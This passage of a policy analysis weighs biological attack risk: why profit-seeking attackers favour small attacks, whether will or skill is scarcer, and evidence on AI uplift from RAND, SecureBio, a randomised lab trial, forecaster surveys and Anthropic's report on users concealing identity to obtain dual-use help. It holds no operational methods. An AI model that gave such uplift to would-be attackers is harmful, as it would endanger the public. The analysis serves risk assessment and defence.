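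People with private motives also used biological agents more often than terrorists did. Carus confirms 21 cases in which somebody acquired and used an agent, 16 by criminals and five by terrorists. Of the five terrorist groups, only Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass murder. The others were the Oregon cult, Kenyan rebels who poisoned livestock, Polish resistance fighters who attacked German occupiers, and Dark Harvest, a British group that was protesting the military's contamination of an island and apparently did not want to hurt anyone.

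The harm was usually small. In Tucker's records, the eight criminal attacks that hurt anyone killed an average of fewer than four people each. His injury count is incomplete, since he lists 31 people injured in all eight attacks and Suzuki alone infected more than twice that many. Correcting for this would still leave the total far below that of the Oregon outbreak. *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), a summary of Carus's later review, likewise reports that illicit use of biological warfare has been more common than many people realise, but that its effects have been relatively limited.

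Carus thought criminals' interest was growing fast, because 40 of his 56 criminal cases dated from the 1990s. Some of that rise must come from better records and from hoaxes. Hoaxes and other threats together made up just over half of the criminal cases, and the FBI recorded more than 150 anthrax hoaxes in 1998, up from one in 1997.

### Why gain favours small attacks

A person who wants money, office or promotion needs three things to go right after the attack. They have to survive it. The damage has to stay limited enough for the prize to keep its value. And they have to escape punishment, or at least avoid it for long enough to enjoy what they have won. Multiplying the chances of all three, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, shows how much of the prize the attacker can expect to enjoy:

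Expected gain = prize × chance of surviving × chance that the damage stays limited × chance of escaping punishment

Take a poisoner who attacks one person and thinks the three chances are 99%, 95% and 40%. The expected gain is about 38% of the prize. For an attack with a contagious disease, let the chances be 80%, 10% and 10%:

0.80 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.008

The expected gain is now less than 1% of the prize. The prize would have to be about 47 times as large for the second attack to be as attractive as the first. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the attacker's risk of dying or going to prison, which would make both attacks less attractive.

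A contagious attack can reduce the value of whatever the attacker hoped to gain. An inheritance is worth less if the banks have closed, as is a seat on the county commission if the county is in quarantine. COVID-19 damaged nearly every economy in the world, so anyone hoping to get rich from a contagious disease would be damaging the place where they meant to spend the money. The risk of self-destruction that restrains a nationalist group therefore also restrains a greedy person, who needs shops, courts and a working currency even if they care about nobody else.

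An attacker who stands to gain and wants to live comfortably also has more to fear from punishment than a fanatic who expects the world to end next year. Larger attacks bring larger investigations, and even the anthrax letters, which killed five people, led to a seven-year inquiry that took more than 600,000 hours of investigators' work and included interviews with over 10,000 witnesses on six continents.

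In the risk formula, the prospect of gain can raise the number of attempts, *N*, while lowering the harm a typical attempt is meant to cause, *H*. Carus's survey fits this fairly well. Criminals used biological agents about three times as often as terrorists did, but none of the criminals whose aims he could establish wanted mass murder. The argument is less reassuring about small attacks, because its only reason for an ordinary poisoner to stop is the risk of getting caught.

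The argument applies less well to revenge than to money. Vengeful people get what they want as soon as their enemy suffers, and may not mind what happens next, so the need to survive and stay free restrains them less. Their attacks usually stay small because they hate particular people, such as a spouse, a rival or an employer, and a disease that spread through a city would mostly kill strangers. That limit disappears when the grievance is against society as a whole, and the motive begins to resemble that of the mass killers whom Torres calls idiosyncratic actors.

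### Threats that would ruin the person making them

An attacker might hope to gain from a threat without carrying it out. But a threat works only if the target believes the attacker would follow through, and this is hard to believe when doing so would ruin the attacker.

Suppose an extortionist would gain 50 points from being paid and lose 500 from releasing a disease that might kill them and their family and wreck the economy they live in. If the target refuses to pay, carrying out the threat would lose the extortionist 500 points and gain them nothing, so someone who only wanted the money wouldn't do it. A target who understands this has a good reason to refuse, and an extortionist who expects a refusal has little reason to make the threat.

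An extortionist who plainly does not mind dying would be easier to believe, but would also have less use for a ransom. Bin Laden's talk of holding weapons as a deterrent was frightening partly because he had just shown that he would provoke a far stronger enemy, but he was not asking for a ransom. Governments that threaten to retaliate have similar trouble being believed, though they have armies and expect to last long enough to benefit from a reputation for keeping their word.

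The record of extortion is consistent with this. The extortionists Carus studied usually threatened a food or grocery company rather than a whole population. Only one was known to be able to carry out his threat; he had a doctorate in microbiology and was convicted in 1996. Carus found no documented case of a terrorist group using biological agents to extort money. But some of the unsolved cases combined political demands with demands for cash, so he could not tell which the extortionists really wanted.

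A threat can do harm even when nobody should believe it. Tucker notes that responding to hoaxes is disruptive and costly, and officials can't ignore a letter just because its writer would be foolish to carry out the threat. The reasoning also holds only if the extortionist stays in control. One who really had a dangerous pathogen could release it by accident, whatever they had decided to do.

### Gains that exist only in the attacker's mind

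The main objection to this argument is that attackers only have to believe they will gain. The Oregon cult's members expected to win control of a county, though they gained nothing. Aum's leaders thought the chosen survivors would guide the world after Armageddon, and R.I.S.E. planned for sixteen people to inherit the Earth and found a new humanity. People with beliefs like Aum's or R.I.S.E.'s expect mass death to bring them what they want, not destroy it. The three probabilities in the formula should therefore be the attacker's own estimates, and a prophet can put all of them at 100%.

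The distinction between attackers who want to gain and those who want to destroy is not very sharp. Asahara, for example, wanted power as well as the apocalypse. Wanting to gain limits the harm an attacker will do only if the gain depends on the existing world carrying on much as before.

People with modest aims can also misjudge the effects of an attack. The sender of the anthrax letters addressed them to famous people but killed others, whether or not he intended to. After a disappointing first attempt, the Oregon attackers tried again and made far more people ill. Neither disease spread widely from person to person. Anthrax is not contagious, and Török and colleagues found only 11 patients in Oregon who had caught the illness from another patient. A similar misjudgement with a disease that passed easily between people could have done much more harm.

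Mistakes matter more here because so many people have something to gain. Suppose that in a population of ten million, 10 people want mass death for its own sake and 10,000 would be willing to kill for money, power or revenge. If one of those 10,000 wrongly decided that a mass-scale attack would benefit them, the number of people who want such an attack would rise from 10 to 11. If one in a hundred made that mistake, it would rise to 110.

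We can't tell from the historical record which of these is closer to the truth. Carus could establish the objective in 49 of his criminal cases, and it was never mass murder. By the same arithmetic that applies to quiet years, the true share could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), which is well above both one in a hundred and one in 10,000.

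## Is will or ability scarcer, and is AI changing that?

No private attacker has managed a mass-scale biological attack, perhaps because almost nobody with the skill wants to carry one out, or because the people who want to have lacked the skill. AI makes it more important to know which explanation is right, because it might spread the skill much faster than universities do. The danger would depend on how many people already want to carry out such an attack.

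### The trained and the willing

One argument that will is scarce is that many people are trained in biology, but biological attacks are rare. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," says Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, says most people don't become terrorists because they're busy.

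The argument that skill is scarce begins with R.I.S.E., al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, which all sought biological weapons but never carried out a successful mass-scale attack. Carus also concluded that skill is scarce, based on a century of cases.

Each side draws its evidence from a different group of people, which skews its conclusion. A collection of plots includes only people who had the will to attack, so ability seems scarcer. Counting peaceful biologists makes will seem scarcer, because most of them never thought of attacking anyone.

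Will and ability can both be scarce, and Holden Karnofsky's argument about AI depends on that. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warns that an AI model might stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people who could make and use them. This is alarming if the skilled and the willing are two small groups that barely overlap. Attacks would then be rare, but an AI adviser could give more of the willing the ability to carry them out. Karnofsky thought that even the best models of 2024 probably could not fill that role yet.

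Nobody knows how few people have both the will and the skill, partly because specialists disagree about how many have the skill. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reports on interviews with people who have long laboratory experience. One expert estimated that tens of thousands of Americans could misuse viral genetic information, while another estimated fewer than a hundred.

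Take 30,000 and 70 as stand-ins for the two estimates. Suppose that one person in a million wants a mass-scale attack, and that skilled people are no more or less likely to want one than anybody else. On the higher estimate, the expected number of Americans with both the skill and the wish is:

30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03

The lower estimate gives 0.00007. If AI made a hundred times as many people capable, the higher figure would rise to 3 and the lower to 0.007. The same increase could therefore produce several potential attackers or almost certainly none, depending on which expert's starting estimate is right.

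The assumption that skill and will are unrelated is also doubtful. Scientists have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd, and years of training probably discourage impulsive people. But someone who already wants to attack can study biology or recruit a biologist, as Aum and al-Qaeda did. And if the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, at least one expert was willing to attack, though apparently not to kill on a mass scale.

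### Why the record can't settle it

Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history and says that so few cases make it very hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is the real barrier. Databases with broader definitions contain more cases, but more cases of the same kind would not do much to settle the question. If few people have the skills to carry out an attack, the rarity of attacks by skilled people is only weak evidence that they seldom want to.

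If 30,000 people could have carried out a mass-scale attack and none tried, then at 95% confidence no more than about one in 10,000 of them was willing. If only 70 could have done it, that upper limit rises to one in 24.

| Americans with the skill | Expected number who also have the wish, at one in a million | The same, if AI makes 100 times as many people capable | Largest share of skilled people who could be willing, if none has tried |
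|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.00007 | 0.007 | About 4% |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 3 | About 0.01% |

If hardly anyone is able to carry out a mass-scale biological attack, the peaceful record of biologists isn't strong evidence that hardly anyone wants to. There are other reasons to doubt that 4% of virologists want to commit mass murder, but they come from what we know about people in general.

Will and ability are also hard to separate within one person. Someone who hates the world but assumes a biological attack is impossible may never consider one. A researcher would classify that person as lacking the will, when the apparent difficulty had kept them from considering it.

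### Knowledge that instructions leave out

Many specialists think AI will change less than Karnofsky fears, because written information was never the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, makes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She notes that since the 1980s people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks these predictions overrate explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and underrate tacit knowledge, the practical know-how they can't fully put into words.

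Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it. Some is spread across a team, so no single member holds all of it, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations also have habits of working and reasoning that help people learn from one another or prevent it.

Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is a Soviet factory that needed five years to reproduce a weapon that scientists elsewhere had already designed. The staff had detailed written instructions but could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them. A terrorist group would usually be worse off. She finds that most covert programmes begin with little relevant expertise and then, like Aum, organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that hinder learning.

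Unlike a manual, an AI model can answer questions, but on this account its answers are still only explicit knowledge. Beginners may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and a correct answer does not give them hands-on skill or experienced colleagues.

Much of this evidence comes from governments that wanted large, reliable arsenals. Someone planning a single attack might settle for much less, so the Soviet delays may overstate the difficulty for a small group. They are also weak evidence about an expert who already has the practical skill. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors who use AI than about novices.

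### Is the barrier falling?

The barrier posed by the need for hands-on skill was changing even before chatbots. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued in an earlier paper that information and communications technology had already partly weakened some aspects of the tacit knowledge barrier.

The most direct reply to Ouagrham-Gormley's position came from RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed difficult chemical work and built a bomb. From this and other cases, they conclude that what makes such projects succeed can be put into words, so a model can pass it on. They then questioned three models released in 2024 and judged that they could already guide a motivated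 user towards a biological weapon.

That is a strong claim to base on conversations, which show what information a model can provide but not whether a person could act on it. The bomb-maker is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and he worked with explosives rather than living organisms. An earlier RAND study, published in January 2024, found no significant improvement in the planning of biological attacks when people used AI, although the two studies measured different things.

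A test by the non-profit SecureBio further supports the reply. It consists of troubleshooting questions that virologists normally learn to answer through experience, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because they can't hold all the scattered pieces in their heads without years of practice. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) presents the result as a sign that a skill once limited to a few experts was spreading.

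Novices who had AI help in a laboratory did no better than those without it. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their safety restrictions lifted for the study. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group (five people).

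The trial had too few successes to rule out a sizeable effect. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. Most beginners still failed with AI's help. The virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected 40% of the AI group and 30% of the other group to succeed, so they badly overestimated how quickly beginners would learn the work.

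All these results concern models that are now old. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) could fairly conclude that the available evidence did not support the popular fears, though it warned that many of the studies were speculative or weak. The AI company Anthropic was less sure by September 2026, writing in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can't offer the same assurance about its current ones. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the person who led the writing of a RAND plan for preventing AI-assisted attacks as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

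### Attempts, success and severity

AI could raise the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds or the harm from a success, which are the three terms of the risk formula. Anterola and colleagues define the added harm as the difference between the product with AI and the product without it:

Added harm = (*N* × *P* × *H* with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *H* without AI)

If AI increased each of the three terms by half, expected harm would more than triple, because the terms are multiplied together (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4).

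Different kinds of AI may affect different terms in the formula. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that general chatbots could give useful knowledge to more people, including malicious ones. Specialised biological tools might increase what skilled people can do. Chatbots would mainly affect attempts and success, while the specialised tools could also make a successful attack worse.

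*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to rate the terms separately. It covers how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts between or within smaller powers affect catastrophic risks, including all kinds of terrorism. It includes three ways AI and such conflicts might help terrorists. In the table, the rating before each arrow is for the near term and the one after it is for a future with more advanced AI.

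| Source of help | More attempts? | More success? | Greater severity? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills brought from war zones | Unlikely → unlikely | Likely → highly likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility → likely | Realistic possibility → likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Low |

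The terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which a "realistic possibility" is a little under 50% and "likely" is 55% to 75%. Each rating is the probability that a factor will increase by any amount, so a "highly likely" increase in success could still be tiny. The ratings also assume that violent groups will get sufficiently capable AI.

Kempkey and colleagues are most confident about success and least confident about severity, because good planning does not remove the practical difficulties of carrying out an attack. They add that the effect could be larger for biological terrorism than their general ratings suggest.

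Their argument about attempts is less convincing. They say that skills from war zones will not lead to more attempts, because better execution does not change anyone's motives. Yet they expect AI planning help to increase attempts by making more people capable. If so, skills from war zones should be able to do the same.

### What forecasters expect

The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which covers large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached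 a particular level of ability.

The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% for the year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. If those rates lasted for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% and 14%, respectively.

Most participants did not expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already done it by April 2025. Experts who were that wrong about how hard the test is for AI may also be wrong about what passing it means, so it doesn't follow that their real estimate is now 1.5%.

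The institute's later survey suggests that forecasters did not make that jump. Before learning the results of the Active Site trial, 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to a similar but slightly broader event in 2028, even though AI had by then passed the virology test. After they saw the results, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them.

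Forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a two-hundredfold difference. The later survey also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, so only part of its 0.2% covers attacks.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the risk would change if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate a little more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If novices' lack of skill were all that prevented such outbreaks, it should have risen about fivefold. The forecasters evidently thought other things mattered too, perhaps including a shortage of people who want to attack, though accidents and expert attackers would also make the total risk depend less on novices' skill.

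A model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI, comes out higher. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This assumes that AI makes an extra tenth of science graduates able to produce a dangerous virus and also helps them plan an attack. The model puts the added toll at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic:

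12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to defeat and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. All of these figures are expert estimates, and the historical record is too short to check them.

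### Could more ability create more will?

All the calculations so far treat the number of willing people as fixed, but it may not be. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre where Batalis works, point out that the belief that chatbots make biological weapons easier to obtain, even if it is false, could attract people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach. Shiro Ishii became more interested in biological weapons because diplomats had thought them worth banning, and public warnings about AI might have a similar effect on somebody today.

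This kind of feedback can make risk grow faster than ability. Imagine 100 people who want mass death but will only act if they think they have a reasonable chance. When the chance of success is 1%, two of them try, and when it is 10%, twenty do:

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 expected successes

20 × 0.10 = 2 expected successes

In this example, each person's chance of success rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%, but the expected number of successes rises a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2, because twenty people try instead of two. If the twenty are mistaken about their improved chances and each still has only a 1% chance, the expected number is 0.2. That is still ten times the original figure, but the police also have ten times as many plots to discover.

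Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about how many people already want to kill on a mass scale than about others being persuaded to. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he fears that there may be a large number of malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will eventually kill millions if AI makes it easy. His "potentially a large number" is a guess, as is every other estimate of how many such people exist.

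Olvera argues, by contrast, that people who want to cause harm still weigh drawbacks and benefits, and that AI has not yet changed their conclusions much. AI may make a biological attack easier to plan, but it does the same for bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks, so a biological attack does not become more attractive by comparison. A nationalist group that fears infecting its own people would have just as much reason to hold back if it had help from AI.

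The early evidence supports her. People used AI to plan several attacks in 2025, including the truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of the fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The Palm Springs bomber held anti-natalist beliefs and used AI for advice, but he still chose a car bomb. Kempkey and colleagues find little evidence that AI made the 2025 attacks more effective. They also cite European police figures showing that in 2024 terrorists attacked people with arson, bombs, knives and guns, and used AI to make propaganda.

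But a few plots from the first years of a technology can't show what people will do when it is much better. Olvera's comparison also applies only to attackers who could get what they want with another weapon. Members of R.I.S.E. could not, and a better chance of success could matter a great deal to people like them. Olvera accepts that the number of such people could grow, for instance if large economic shifts left many people desperate and angry.

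AI therefore seems unlikely to change the aims of most extremists. Greater ability would strengthen the will to attempt a biological attack mainly among the small number who already want destruction on a scale that ordinary weapons can't provide.

### Anthropic's five cases

Evidence about what people do with AI is rare because chatbot conversations are normally private. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for work that could help develop biological weapons. It believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

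The users were working scientists, and several of the projects had state support. The cases show little else about who they were or what they wanted. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All the research was dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help develop either a medicine or a weapon. In two cases the stated purpose was largely medical.

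The users had hidden who they were or what they were working on, but this is much weaker evidence of bad intent than it would be if they had been allowed to use Claude openly. Anthropic does not offer its services in their countries, so a scientist doing harmless work would also have had to hide to use it.

The company adds that skilled wrongdoers hide their intentions, and that researchers may not know what their own work is for, as happened to many scientists in the Soviet programme. Both points are true, but they make the question almost impossible to answer from conversations alone, because a scientist with good intentions, one with bad intentions and one misled by their government might all ask Claude for the same thing.

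Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the report before its release, was much less cautious. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber may be right about some of the cases, but the published report does not show it. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude.

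Even if Weber is right, the cases would be evidence about governments, which have usually built biological weapons without using them. None of the five involves a terrorist, a cult or a lone attacker who wanted mass deaths. Such people may still have tried to use AI for this purpose without appearing among the cases, because Anthropic chose its most notable ones, sees only its own service and may miss people who hide their aims well. The cases also can't show that AI gave unskilled people a new ability, since these users were already scientists. In one case, the company judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical.

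Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, which gives a rough idea of how common such work is. It found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.
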